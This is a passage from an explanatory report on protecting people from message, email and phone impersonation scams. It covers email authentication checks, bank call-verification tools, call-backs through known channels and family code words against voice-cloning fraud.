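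Messaging platforms' share of all cases rose from about 24 to 27.6 per cent, even though cases on them fell slightly, because cases involving calls and social media fell much faster. Cases rose by a total of 242 in two categories and fell by 3,065 in the other three. Even if all 242 additional cases came from criminals who had changed channels, they would offset only about 8 per cent of the fall.

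Despite these totals, some criminals may have switched from phone calls to messaging platforms, where cases might otherwise have fallen by much more than 2 per cent. Police believe scammers are moving from phone lines to online platforms. They cite having shut down 19 per cent fewer mobile lines than a year earlier, but 13 per cent more WhatsApp lines and 72 per cent more websites. This is weak evidence, because police also say they have become better at finding online accounts and sites.

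Courier scams are a clearer example of fraud that now reaches people outside the SMS system. Singapore police describe iMessages that claim a parcel has an invalid address and ask for a small redelivery fee. The link leads to a fake courier website that collects card or bank details. In some cases the criminals add the victim's card to their own Apple Pay or Google Pay. iMessages travel through Apple's servers, so the phone companies can't check the sender against the register.

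However, criminals who move lose the advantage of forging a courier's usual sender ID, which makes a text appear under the courier's name, below its genuine messages. Police say these messages come from overseas numbers or from email addresses full of random characters. Messages from such addresses may deceive fewer people, so a register can still help even if criminals move.

Singapore has also started to regulate the other channels. In August 2026 it issued a code of practice with anti-scam requirements for messaging services, and extended these rules to iMessage and Google Messages.

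### Verified business profiles

Some messaging systems check a business before they show its name. RCS, the internet-based successor to SMS, lets a business create a profile with a name, a logo and a description. Google or a phone company confirms that the applicant represents the brand, and the recipient's messaging app then shows a verification mark. The name comes from this approved profile, so the sender can't type a new one for each message, which is possible with an unregulated sender ID.

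Anyone can install the WhatsApp Business app and enter a company name, so a business profile by itself proves little. A blue tick beside the name shows that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has verified the business. A criminal can put a picture of a tick in a profile photo, so the recipient should look for the tick next to the name, where only the app can place it.

Before relying on a verified profile:

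1. Open the profile and read the full name, not just the logo.
2. Check that the app itself displays the verification mark.
3. Compare the profile with earlier messages from the organisation, or with the contact details on its website.

A missing mark is weak evidence of fraud, because many honest businesses have never applied for one. If the recipient's phone can't receive RCS, the messaging provider may also send the message as an ordinary SMS without the mark, so the recipient has to rely on the sender ID.

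A valid mark doesn't protect against a criminal who has broken into the business's account. It also doesn't help with messages from relatives, since these profiles are for organisations and even a daughter's genuine messages have no mark.

### What email authentication proves

An email can carry two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the "From" line, and mail servers use the other to return messages they can't deliver. A criminal can use a different domain (the part after the @ sign) in each address.

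Three checks test whether a domain's owner authorised an email. They use records the owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains.

| Check | What the receiving mail service does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Compares the sending server with the domain's list of permitted servers | The server may send mail for the domain in the return address |
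| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Uses the domain's public key to check a digital signature | The domain signed the message, and nobody has since changed the signed parts |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM | The domain that the recipient sees authorised the message |

DMARC needs only one of the other two checks to succeed:

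DMARC pass = (SPF pass and matching domain) or (DKIM pass and matching domain)

DMARC's matching requirement catches forgeries that pass SPF and DKIM. Suppose a criminal who owns crook.example wants to pose as supplier.example. He sends an email from his own server, uses crook.example in the return address, signs the message with his own key, and writes "accounts@supplier.example" in the "From" line. SPF and DKIM both pass because crook.example did authorise the email. DMARC fails because neither check concerned supplier.example.

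What happens next depends partly on the policy that the owner of supplier.example has published. The owner can ask mail services to take no special action ("none"), to treat the message as suspicious, usually by moving it to the spam folder ("quarantine"), or to refuse it ("reject").

Some owners hesitate to choose "reject" because genuine emails can fail too. An automatically forwarded email may arrive from a server that isn't on the original domain's list, so SPF fails. A mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of an email changes the signed text, so DKIM fails. If both happen to the same email, it fails DMARC.

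#### Adoption

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email with SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC policy. Google applies this rule to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer email services in 2025.

However, a domain can meet these rules with a DMARC policy of "none", which doesn't ask mail services to stop forgeries. Counts of domains with a DMARC record therefore overstate how many do ask. A small supplier that sends a few invoices a day is below the bulk threshold and may have no DMARC policy, although a criminal may gain more from forging its invoices than from forging a shop's newsletter.

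In Gmail on a computer, recipients can see the results of the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks by opening the menu beside the reply button and choosing "Show original". A DMARC pass confirms only the domain, so the next step is to read the address character by character.

### Lookalike domains and compromised mailboxes

A criminal who can't pass the checks for supplier.example can register a similar domain, such as supplier-accounts.example. Because he owns that domain, he can publish correct records for it, sign every email and pass all three checks. The checks work as designed, but they can't detect that the recipient meant to deal with another company.

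A criminal may not need his own domain. An email's "From" line can include a display name as well as an address, and phone mail apps often show only the name. He can open a free Gmail account, enter the daughter's name and write "Mum, can you pay this today?" The email passes DMARC because it did come from gmail.com. Google's signature shows which service sent the message, but not that the account belongs to the daughter.

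A criminal can also replay an email signed with DKIM, just as he can copy a signed "yes" into another conversation. The signature covers the text and selected headers, but not the instructions that tell servers where to deliver the email. He can get a large company's system to send him an email containing his own wording, for instance in a field he fills in. He can then send the signed email on to thousands of other people. If he doesn't change the signed parts, the email can still pass DKIM and DMARC.

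If a criminal takes over a real mailbox, his emails have a genuine address, server and signature, and he can reply within an existing conversation about an invoice. As with a hijacked messaging account, authentication confirms which account sent the message but not who was using it.

Criminals use these methods in business email compromise, where they pose as a supplier, a customer or a senior colleague. Singapore police recorded 262 cases in the first half of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier. Losses almost tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, which is about S$219,000 per case in 2026. The figures don't separate forged addresses from compromised mailboxes, so it is unclear how many of these frauds stricter DMARC policies would have stopped.

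In a common version of this fraud, the victim receives a short message saying that a supplier has new bank details. The invoice may include the supplier's real address, letterhead, signature and company stamp. Victims often find out only when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

In another version, an email that appears to come from the chief executive asks an employee to buy gift cards. Sometimes the criminal first gets the employee's personal mobile number and asks for the gift card codes on WhatsApp, where the company's email domain checks don't apply.

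## Calling back through a known channel

A mother who receives "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" can ring her daughter on the number she has had for years. If her daughter answers and knows nothing about a bill, the message is a fraud, however well the criminal wrote it. This is an out-of-band check, which confirms a message through a channel the sender did not choose. It works equally well for a customer who gets a worrying text from her bank, or a clerk who gets an email about a supplier's new account number.

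1. Stop. Don't pay, share a code or approve anything in an app.
2. End the contact. Hang up or leave the chat.
3. Choose a route you already had, such as a number you saved before the message came, the number on the back of a bank card, or an app you open yourself.
4. Reach the person, or somebody who is with them. Ask whether they sent the message and what the money is for.
5. Act only once they have confirmed it. Check the payment details on the same call instead of trusting those in the message.

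### Why a perfect imitation doesn't help

A criminal who clones the daughter's voice may fool her mother on a call he makes himself. But when the mother rings the old number, the network connects her to whichever phone holds it. Forging the daughter's caller ID doesn't help him, because it doesn't redirect calls made to her number. He also can't know whether the mother will ring the old number, try the landline or ask a flatmate to knock on the door.

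To survive the check, he has to control two channels:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first)

The last term is the chance that a criminal who controls the first channel also controls the second. A call-back is useful only if this chance is small.

Suppose that half of all urgent requests for money are fraudulent. Suppose also that when the mother rings the old number, an honest daughter answers and confirms the request 80 per cent of the time, while a criminal manages to answer and pass as her 2 per cent of the time. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and lowers the chance of fraud from 50 to about 2.4 per cent. If the mother calls back on a messaging account that the criminal has hijacked, he might answer with a cloned voice 80 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 1, so a confirmation leaves the chance of fraud at 50 per cent.

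If a man who has fallen for an investment fraud asks his sister for a loan, he will still confirm the request when she calls him back. She may notice the fraud if she also asks what the money is for and who told him to pay it.

### How a call-back goes wrong

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The number came from the message | It doesn't match a saved contact, the bank card or the official website | Hang up and use a number from one of those |
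| The call goes through a hijacked app | The request and the call-back use the same account | Ring the ordinary phone number or use a different service |
| A criminal has taken over the phone line | The person's own phone has lost service, or the voice avoids simple questions | Contact someone near them, who can also alert the phone company |
| Nobody answers | The call rings out or goes to voicemail | Try relatives, friends or the workplace, and don't pay yet |
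| The caller objects to the check | Threats, deadlines or orders not to hang up | Hang up anyway and call somebody you trust |

Criminals exploit the first of these mistakes. A text or email reports a problem with the recipient's bank account and gives a number to ring. The caller hears hold music and an automated menu before a "specialist" answers, according to CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026). The specialist may recite the first six digits of her card to prove he works for the bank, but many customers share these digits because they often identify only the bank and type of card. He then asks for passwords or codes, or tells her to move her money to a "safe account". The bank points out that the fraud works partly because ringing a number feels cautious.

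An HSBC customer in Australia rang the number in a fraudulent message and gave the criminal two six-digit passcodes. The bank argued that he had disclosed them voluntarily. AFCA, which rules on complaints against Australian financial firms, disagreed because the criminal had used coercion and urgency, according to Mondaq. It ordered HSBC to repay the loss with interest and to pay A$5,000 towards legal costs and A$1,000 for non-financial loss.

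A criminal can also trigger a convincing confirmation during the call. CommBank's *Stay aware of the latest scams and alerts* describes callers who offer to book a branch appointment, then book it on the bank's real website. The customer gets a confirmation text, which the caller uses to win her trust, but the text shows only that somebody made a booking. If she hung up and called the bank herself, the booking would not help the caller.

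#### When nobody answers

An unanswered call is harder to interpret, because a daughter who really has broken her phone can't answer it. Suppose again that half of these messages are fraudulent, and that the real daughter answers her old number 70 per cent of the time when the message is fraudulent and 5 per cent of the time when it is genuine. The call then goes unanswered for 30 per cent of fraudulent messages and 95 per cent of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.32. An unanswered call therefore lowers the chance of fraud from 50 to about 24 per cent.

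So silence is mild evidence in the sender's favour, but it still leaves nearly one chance in four that the money will go to a criminal. It is even weaker evidence if the criminal knew the daughter was on a flight and timed the message for it. The mother needs to reach someone who can speak to her daughter in person.

#### Pressure to stay on the line

A genuine bank has no reason to stop a customer from calling it back. PayPlan, a British debt advice provider, says it is a warning sign if a caller pressures someone not to hang up or contact the bank separately. An Australian police officer quoted in CommBank's *Warning as impersonation scams become more sophisticated* (2026) advises people to treat unexpected contact from a bank as a potential scam if it comes with extreme pressure to act quickly and hand over personal information.

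Calling someone else can still stop a fraud at a late stage. In May 2025, a man in Singapore rang 1799, the national anti-scam helpline, after withdrawing S$40,000. He kept telling the helpline worker that an "undercover officer" was waiting downstairs for the money. The worker calmly pointed out the signs of a scam and told him to go to the police, and he lost nothing (Mothership, 2025).

### Checking whether the bank is really calling

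Banks sometimes ring customers unexpectedly, so some have made these calls easier to check. In Britain, a customer can hang up and dial 159 to reach her own bank. This protects her because she dials the number herself, so an incoming call that shows "159" is not evidence that her bank is calling.

Other banks put the check in their apps. With CommBank's CallerCheck, the customer asks the caller to verify the call, and the bank sends a notice to her app. She logs in, opens the message and selects "Yes, I want to continue". If a notice appears when she isn't on a call with the bank, she should select "No", and the bank will lock her access as a precaution, according to CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?*.

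The bank also uses CallerCheck to identify customers who ring in. In principle, a criminal could ring the bank in a customer's name while keeping her on another line, then tell her to approve the notice. She would have to spot that the notice referred to a call she had made, not one she had received. CommBank already warns of callers who ask customers to approve an app notification to "stop" a transaction, so it is important to read what the notice says.

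The British online bank Monzo avoids this problem because its customers don't have to approve anything. The app's Call Status shows whether a member of staff is talking to them. Fraudsters may blame a technical fault or say that their specialist team doesn't appear in the app, and Monzo tells customers to hang up if they hear this. It also promises never to ask customers to accept a notification during a call. CommBank and the Singaporean bank DBS do ask customers to accept one, so someone with accounts at two banks can't apply one bank's rule to the other.

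App checks also leave some customers out. According to DBS's *Customer Call Verification*, the bank's check requires a digital token, which lets customers approve actions on their phones. Customers who use a physical token can't yet use the check. Monzo's status display needs an internet connection, and the bank advises customers who are offline not to speak to anyone claiming to be from Monzo until they can check.

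A bank can also call customers through its app. Westpac, an Australian bank, says its SafeCall feature shows the bank's branding and the reason for the call. OCBC, another Singaporean bank, planned to begin similar calls to business customers in the first half of 2026. Once a bank calls this way, customers have reason to be suspicious of an ordinary phone call from someone claiming to represent it.

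#### Usage and effect

| Service | Reported use | What the figure doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| CallerCheck | 3.8 million uses in the year to June 2024 | How many callers were impostors |
| Monzo Call Status | About 700 fraud reports a month in 2023 | How many of these customers would otherwise have lost money |
| ING's call check | More than 10,000 customers a month | How many checks exposed an impostor |
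| 159 | More than 400,000 calls in 2025–26 | How many calls prevented a loss |

The CallerCheck figure, from CommBank (2024), may include routine checks on customers who rang the bank. Customers' scam losses halved that year, and by mid-2025 they were 76 per cent below their peak, according to CommBank (2025). But the bank had introduced several other measures, including one that warns customers when an account name doesn't match the account number, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to CallerCheck.

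Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023) first gave the figure as a count of reports. The bank later described it as 700 fraud attempts that customers avoid each month, but some of those customers may have recognised the fraud first and opened Call Status only to report it.

Daily calls to 159, which Stop Scams UK runs, rose by 29 per cent in a year, according to the organisation's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026). It calculates savings of £4.5 million by assuming that 1 per cent of the calls each prevented a loss of £1,000. At Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, reported cases of criminals posing as the police or a bank rose by 4 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to the bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer*. There is no sign yet that 159 has reduced this kind of fraud.

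The Dutch bank ING makes the most specific claim of an effect. Its *Belgium launch ‘check the call’ fraud feature* (2025) reports that the bank's app check "saw helpdesk fraud reduced by 43 percent in 2024". In helpdesk fraud, criminals pose as bank staff. Across all Dutch banks, however, the number of victims fell by 30 per cent that year and losses by 20 per cent, according to the Dutch trade publication Security Management. It also credits other bank measures, more alert customers and arrests.

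Much of ING's improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway. If its 43 per cent refers to victims, ING ended the year with about 19 per cent fewer than if it had followed the national trend (0.57/0.70 = 0.81). If it refers to losses, they were about 29 per cent lower than on that trend. The national totals include ING, so the gap between ING and the other banks was somewhat wider. But ING's *New Dutch functionality to unmask scammers* (2024) shows that the bank began phasing in the feature only in April, and other differences between the banks could explain the gap. After falling, national losses rose by more than €3 million in 2025, to €25.8 million, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Banks are calling out social media platforms*.

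### Payments at work

A business can turn the call-back into a fixed rule, so that no employee has to decide whether the chief executive sounds suspicious. When an email gives new bank details for a supplier:

1. Put the change on hold.
2. Find the supplier's number in a record that predates the email, not on the new invoice.
3. Ring a known contact and ask them to read out the new details.
4. Write down who called, which number they used and who confirmed the change.
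5. Have a second person check this record before approving the payment.

Employees can apply the same rule to instructions from senior managers by calling the number in the company directory. In the gift-card frauds that the Singapore Police Force describes, employees realise that the email was fake only after asking their bosses or colleagues. Asking before they bought the cards would have prevented the loss.

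A second approver adds little protection if both people look at the same forged invoice. Suppose each misses one fake in five. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 25. But an invoice that deceives the first person will often deceive the second, so both could miss close to one in five. The second person adds much more protection by checking that someone made the call and which number they dialed.

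A call-back costs little compared with the possible loss. Business email compromise in Singapore causes an average loss of about S$219,000 per case. Even if only 1 in 1,000 requests to change bank details were fraudulent, skipping the call would cost an average of S$219 per request. A documented procedure may also affect an insurance claim after a loss. Insurance Business' *Phone scams cause 28% of APP fraud losses* advises brokers to ask whether clients use independently verified numbers and require two approvals above a set amount, because an insurer may reject a claim if the client didn't take reasonable precautions required by the policy.

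The bank can provide a last check. Westpac questions customers about new payments that look risky and refuses a payment if the answers point strongly to a scam. Thornhill (2025), writing for the bank, mentions a customer who narrowly avoided losing A$1.2 million to a criminal posing as a conveyancer (someone who handles the legal side of buying a property).

Many small firms don't check consistently. In CommBank's September 2025 research, 55 per cent of small businesses said they had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the past six months, and 48 per cent said they verify suspicious information. The 55 per cent would include a firm that checked one invoice and paid the rest without checking. Some of the other 45 per cent may have had no new details to check.

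Fake requests that look like ordinary work are particularly likely to fool people. SecurityBrief Asia reports that in a phishing drill at workplaces in Singapore, people were more likely to click on messages that seemed to come from colleagues than on those that looked like external warnings. A rule to call back about every change of bank details also covers requests that seem routine.

### Why people skip the check

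CommBank surveyed 3,157 Australians in January 2026 for *Why scams still succeed* (2026). Of the respondents who had been scammed, 87 per cent had made no independent check before they realised it was a scam. Many thought a check was unnecessary or didn't know how or where to make one, and 56 per cent said the scam had worked because it seemed legitimate.

Thirty per cent of the victims had suspected a scam but went ahead. The bank attributes this to urgency, familiarity and the appeal of the offer. One older customer doubted a cryptocurrency investment but continued because the criminals had returned some of her money.

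The same figure implies that about 70 per cent of victims had no such suspicion, so advice to check whenever something feels wrong would not have helped them. A better rule is to call back whenever a message asks for money, codes or new payment details, however ordinary it seems.

In the experiment, participants judged whether mock investment adverts were scams and were right 62 per cent of the time. If half of the adverts were genuine, guessing would have scored 50 per cent. People over 65 did slightly better than those aged 18 to 24 (64 per cent against 60), but they were less likely to seek help in real life. CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* (2026) reports that only 4.7 per cent of victims over 65 had spoken to someone before realising it was a scam, against 7 per cent of all victims. Of the older victims who made no checks, 53 per cent had thought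 checking was unnecessary.

These results explain why victims don't check, but not how much checking would have helped. The bank doesn't report how many people who escaped a scam had made an independent check. If that figure were also 13 per cent, the survey would provide no evidence that checks work. The survey did find that people most often avoided scams by spotting warning signs, remembering advice or verifying the request. The experiment tested whether people could recognise a fraudulent advert, not whether a warning or delay would make them call to check.

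### Practice calls and payment delays

Singapore has tried to teach the habit through practice. From March to August 2026, volunteers in its National Simulated Scams Exercise received automated calls, based on real scam scripts, from fake government officials. The police said about 5,000 people had taken part by late August.

The number of participants doesn't show whether the exercise prevented any fraud. People chose to join, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *National Simulated Scams Exercise* (2026) explains, so they may already have been more careful than others. A controlled trial could give a randomly chosen half of the volunteers their practice calls six months later than the rest. Researchers could then make an unannounced test call to everyone and compare how many people in each group hung up and rang the real agency.

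Banks can also create time for a call-back by delaying the payment. Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks have held or rejected digital transfers from accounts with at least S$50,000 if more than half of the balance would leave within 24 hours. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) calls the 24-hour hold a "cognitive break", during which the customer can cancel the transfer.

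A delay suits frauds in which victims send the money themselves, and these made up 80.8 per cent of reported scams in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5 per cent from a year earlier, compared with 14.4 per cent for all scams. The larger fall is consistent with the hold working, but tougher sentencing and other new measures may also have contributed.

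Most frauds are too small to trigger this rule. It applies only when more than S$25,000 leaves the account within a day, but 78 per cent of the reported cases involved less than S$10,000. Banks may hold smaller payments for other reasons, but a mother who sends S$1,000 to a "new number" will probably face no delay unless she chooses to wait. The rule also doesn't cover cash withdrawals, and police report that criminals still tell victims to hand over cash in person.

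## Agreeing and using a family code word

A call-back fails if the daughter really has lost her phone, because nobody answers her old number. A secret code word that the family agreed on in advance still works. The daughter can say it from a borrowed phone, and a criminal who has cloned her voice can't say it unless he has learned or guessed it.

The FBI's public alert *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists a secret family word or phrase first among its tips, but gives no instructions for choosing or using one. It also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is weaker advice because listeners can barely tell a good voice clone from the real speaker.

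### Setting up a code word

1. Choose it at random. Open a book at two random pages and take an unusual noun from each.
2. Share it in person. Nobody should put it in a text, an email or a group chat.
3. Agree when to ask for it. The rule should cover every unexpected request for money, login codes or secrecy, even if the voice and number seem right.
4. Agree who says it. The person who made the call says the word. The person who received the call asks for it, gives no hints and allows one try.
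5. Practise every few months, in person.
6. Replace it after any real use, and whenever an outsider may have heard or read it.
7. Agree what happens if somebody forgets it. Nobody pays until they have reached the person another way, such as on a number they already had.

If the request comes as a text, the mother can ask the sender to ring her and say the code word, so that the word doesn't stay in the chat.

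Using two unrelated nouns also avoids the problem of someone saying the code word by accident. Whenever an editor at Scientific American suggested a word, her partner thought of a situation in which hostage-takers might happen to say it.

### Where advisers differ

Most advisers agree on the outline but not the details. The table compares Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, Age UK's *AI scams* and advice from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

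| Adviser | Choosing the word | Sharing it | Storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank | Simple but random | In person | On paper if necessary, never digitally |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance | Hard to guess, so no pet names or birthdays | In person or through an encrypted channel | A password manager is acceptable |
| Age UK | A word that only close family know | Never by text or online | No specific advice |
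| EFF | Easy to remember in a panic, such as a family joke or a familiar object | No specific advice | On paper, especially for people with weaker memories |

Writing the code word on paper is safer than it sounds, because the criminal is usually far away and, as EFF points out, unlikely to break into the house to find it. A password manager keeps the word encrypted, but a family member who has lost their phone may not be able to open it when they need the word.

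An old chat is a bad place for the word, because a criminal who hijacks the account may be able to search its messages. End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but both phones usually keep a readable copy. Age UK's rule is therefore safer than the Alliance's. Relatives who live too far apart to meet can agree on the word by calling a number they already have.

### How hard a code word is to guess

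If a family picks its word at random from a list of N words, and a criminal gets k different tries, his chance of success is:

P = k / N

| How the family chose | One try | Three tries |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten likely pet names | 10% | 30% |
| One random word from a list of 2,000 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 0.15% |
| Two random words from the same list | 1 in 4 million | 3 in 4 million |

The first row assumes that the ten names are equally likely. If the dog has its own Instagram page, one try may be enough.

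One random word is hard enough to guess as a family code word, because an impostor can test a guess only by saying it to a relative, who should hang up if it is wrong. A second word mainly helps to prevent accidental matches. A single random word would be a terrible password for a website, because someone who steals the site's password database may be able to test billions of guesses on their own computer.

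Leaks are a bigger danger than guesses. Suppose that half of all urgent requests for money are fraudulent, that real relatives remember the word 90 per cent of the time, and that 2 per cent of criminals have somehow learned it. With one random word from a list of 2,000, a criminal's chance of giving the right answer is:

0.02 + 0.98 × (1/2,000) = 0.0205

The right word then has a likelihood ratio of 0.0205/0.9, or about 0.023, and lowers the chance of fraud from 50 to about 2.2 per cent. With two random words, the result would still be about 2.2 per cent, because a longer phrase does not make a leak less likely. If the family had used one of the ten pet names and allowed three tries, the right answer would lower the chance of fraud only to about 26 per cent.

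Families have good reason to rehearse the code word, because a wrong or missing answer is informative only if real relatives usually remember it. Under the same assumptions, such an answer raises the chance of fraud from 50 to about 91 per cent. If real relatives forgot the word 40 per cent of the time, it would raise the chance only to about 71 per cent, and the family would soon get used to excusing failed checks.

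### Personal questions and video calls

A family without a code word can ask a question that only the real person should be able to answer. EFF's examples include the name of a cat and when the two people last saw each other. Neither is safe if the answer is on social media. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,696 US adults for *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*. About half said they take online quizzes or surveys, or download free apps, on social media, which AARP warns can give criminals the answers to security questions.

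Criminals can also find family details in public records. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted people in the United States about proving their identity. One participant gave false answers to official security questions and memorised them, because anyone could find the true answers in obituaries or public databases.

The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* recommends asking for exact details of a shared memory without giving the caller any personal information. "Was it Cornwall where you lost your shoe?" reveals most of the story, so a criminal only has to say yes. "What went wrong on the beach that summer?" is much harder to guess. The answer should also be something nobody has written down, because a criminal who controls the daughter's messaging account may find it there.

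Questions like this need no preparation, but their answers are less reliable than a code word. The mother and daughter may remember the holiday differently, and EFF warns that people forget even basic things when they panic.

A video call is an even weaker check. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests one as an extra step because a criminal is less likely to have prepared both a fake voice and a fake video, but it still advises people to ask for the safe word. Age UK warns that fakes can now pass the old tests of turning the head or waving a hand. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt but joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. All of them were fake, and he paid out HK$200 million (about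 $25.6 million).

### Weaknesses of a fixed secret

A code word becomes less secure each time someone uses it. Someone nearby may overhear it, and a typed word stays in the chat. Families can also expose it by accident. An editor at Scientific American proposed a secret question and answer to her family, but one relative immediately posted the answer in a group text, so they had to choose another.

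A criminal can also ask for the word. He might ring the daughter in her mother's cloned voice and say, "I've had a strange call. What was our word again?" If she tells him, he can ring her mother in the daughter's voice and give the right answer. The rule that only the caller says the word prevents this, because the daughter received the call. He could still persuade her to ring him on a "new number", so nobody should say the word on a call to a number that came from a message.

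Rehearsing the code can give criminals a similar opportunity. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that relatives occasionally ask each other for the code, because people easily forget a word they rarely use. But a family that does this by phone gets used to answering the same question a criminal would ask. Practising in person, such as at the dinner table, is safer.

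The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know the word. If each person independently has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2 per cent, this comes to about 4 per cent for two people and 11 per cent for six. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommends a word that only two people know. A family of six would then need 15 words, one for each pair, and each person would have to remember five. Most families will probably accept the greater risk of one shared word, but they shouldn't also use it with friends or colleagues.

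Even a code word that stays secret would not protect a family from every fraud. A man who has fallen for an investment fraud will give the right word when he asks his sister for a loan, so she still needs to ask what the money is for. A real kidnapper can force his victim to say the word. Relatives can agree on a second word that means "I'm being forced", but then they have to remember both words and not confuse them.

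### Two-way challenges and rotating codes

A single code word identifies the caller but not the person who answers. The daughter may want to know that she has reached her mother before she gives her the address of the hospital. They can solve this with a pair of words, where the daughter says the first and her mother replies with the second. But anyone who overhears both words can use them later.

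A rotating code prevents this kind of reuse. Another editor at Scientific American set one up with his brother, using an authenticator app like those that produce login codes for websites. He created a QR code that both brothers linked to their apps. To check the other, one brother asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads out the first three digits of the six-digit code in his app, and the one who asked replies with the last three.

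The QR code gives both phones the same secret key, K. In most authenticator apps, each phone then calculates:

code = six digits derived from MAC(K, ⌊t/30⌋)

Here MAC is the same kind of keyed hash that Signal uses, t is the time in seconds, and ⌊t/30⌋ is the number of complete 30-second periods since a fixed date. Both phones have the same key and nearly the same time, so they show the same digits without contacting each other. Someone who overhears a code can't work out the next one.

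A three-digit code has only 1,000 possible values, so it is easier to guess than one random word from a list of 2,000. It is still good enough if the criminal gets only one try.

Changing the code every 30 seconds doesn't stop a criminal who talks to both relatives at once. He calls the mother in her daughter's voice and the daughter in her mother's voice. When the mother asks for the number, he asks the daughter for it and repeats her three digits to the mother. He then gives the mother's three digits to the daughter, so each believes she has checked the other.

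The family can block this attack by agreeing that the caller always reads first. Since the criminal made both calls, both women wait for him to read three digits he doesn't have.

| Method | Can an eavesdropper reuse it? | Does it identify both people? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | Yes | No | One conversation and occasional practice |
| Pair of words | Yes | Yes | Two words to remember, in the right order |
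| Numbered list of words, each used once | No | Only if each person gives a word | Everyone keeps a copy and crosses out used words |
| Rotating code in an app | Not after it expires | Yes | Everyone needs the app, the key and a working phone |

The app's greatest drawback is its dependence on a phone, since the message to "Mum" typically comes with a story about a lost or broken one. If the daughter's story is true, she may have no way to produce the code. If the family accepts an old code word instead, a criminal can bypass the rotating code by saying the phone is broken. A paper list in a wallet works without a phone, but it isn't much help if she has lost her bag too. For most families, a single word with a firm rule about who says it is probably the better choice.

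### Children, memory loss and panic

Some parents already use a code word for school pick-ups. One Scientific American editor's family gave her one when she was in elementary school. If a stranger claimed her parents had sent him, she was supposed to ask for the word. The family now keeps the word mainly to protect her parents from scams.

As on a phone call, the person making the claim has to say the word. Young children may find this rule hard to apply and tell the word to a best friend or anyone who asks. Using a separate word for pick-ups would keep such a slip from exposing the word the adults use to confirm money requests. A word the family has used since the children were in primary school may have reached a few classmates, so it is worth replacing.

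For someone with memory loss, EFF recommends writing the word down. A card beside the phone can remind her of both the rule and the word, but visitors can read it, and she may read it out to a criminal who asks. A safer card would say "Ask for the family word, then ring Anna before paying", with Anna's number underneath. Anna can then check the answer, so the person with memory loss doesn't have to know the word. If her memory loss is severe, she may forget to look at the card, so the family will need a safeguard that doesn't depend on her, such as limits on her account.

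Blind people may be especially reliant on the phone. One participant told Oommen and Sharma that voice verification may be the channel most vulnerable to AI. A spoken code word needs no screen, but a paper reminder would have to be in braille or another format the person can read.

In May 2026, a man told Deborah Del Mastro, who lives in California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying for help, then cut off the recording. According to Arshad, he ordered Del Mastro not to speak and kept her following his instructions for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She learned the truth only when she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

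Del Mastro probably had no chance to ask her "daughter" for a code word, because the voice was on the line so briefly. She could have demanded that the man get the word from her daughter, but that would have meant defying someone who seemed ready to hurt her. In such a call, a second person who can quietly ring or text the daughter is likely to be more useful than a code word. The caller seems to have known this, because he asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro.

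Jennifer DeStefano, who received a similar call, asked in written testimony to the US Senate how often anyone stops a loved one in despair to check their identity, and answered "more than likely, never". Farid likes code words because they are simple and, if people have the "clarity of mind" to ask for them, hard to get around.

Rehearsal might make asking for the code word more automatic. The National Cybersecurity Alliance offers an online practice exercise with an AI voice, which it warns may cry or yell. This is more like a real call than a reminder at dinner, but it could distress some people.

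Asking for the code word also gives the victim a moment to think. EFF suggests using that moment to consider whether the child is really in Mexico and whether calling the child's own phone would answer the question. A mother who asks for the word and then hangs up may avoid the fraud even if nobody in the family can remember the word.

### How many families have a code word

Surveys suggest that most people don't have a family code word. The surveys come from three banks, CommBank, BNZ (*AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour*) and RBC (*Fact or fiction?*, 2026), and from Malwarebytes (*Face Value*, 2026), which sells security software.

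| Country | Organisation | Date | People surveyed | Have a code word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | CommBank | September 2025 | 1,988 | 20% |
| New Zealand | BNZ | September 2025 | 1,070 | 7% |
| Canada | RBC | January 2026 | 1,540 | 27% |
| US, UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland combined | Malwarebytes | March 2026 | 1,500 | 18% or 13% |

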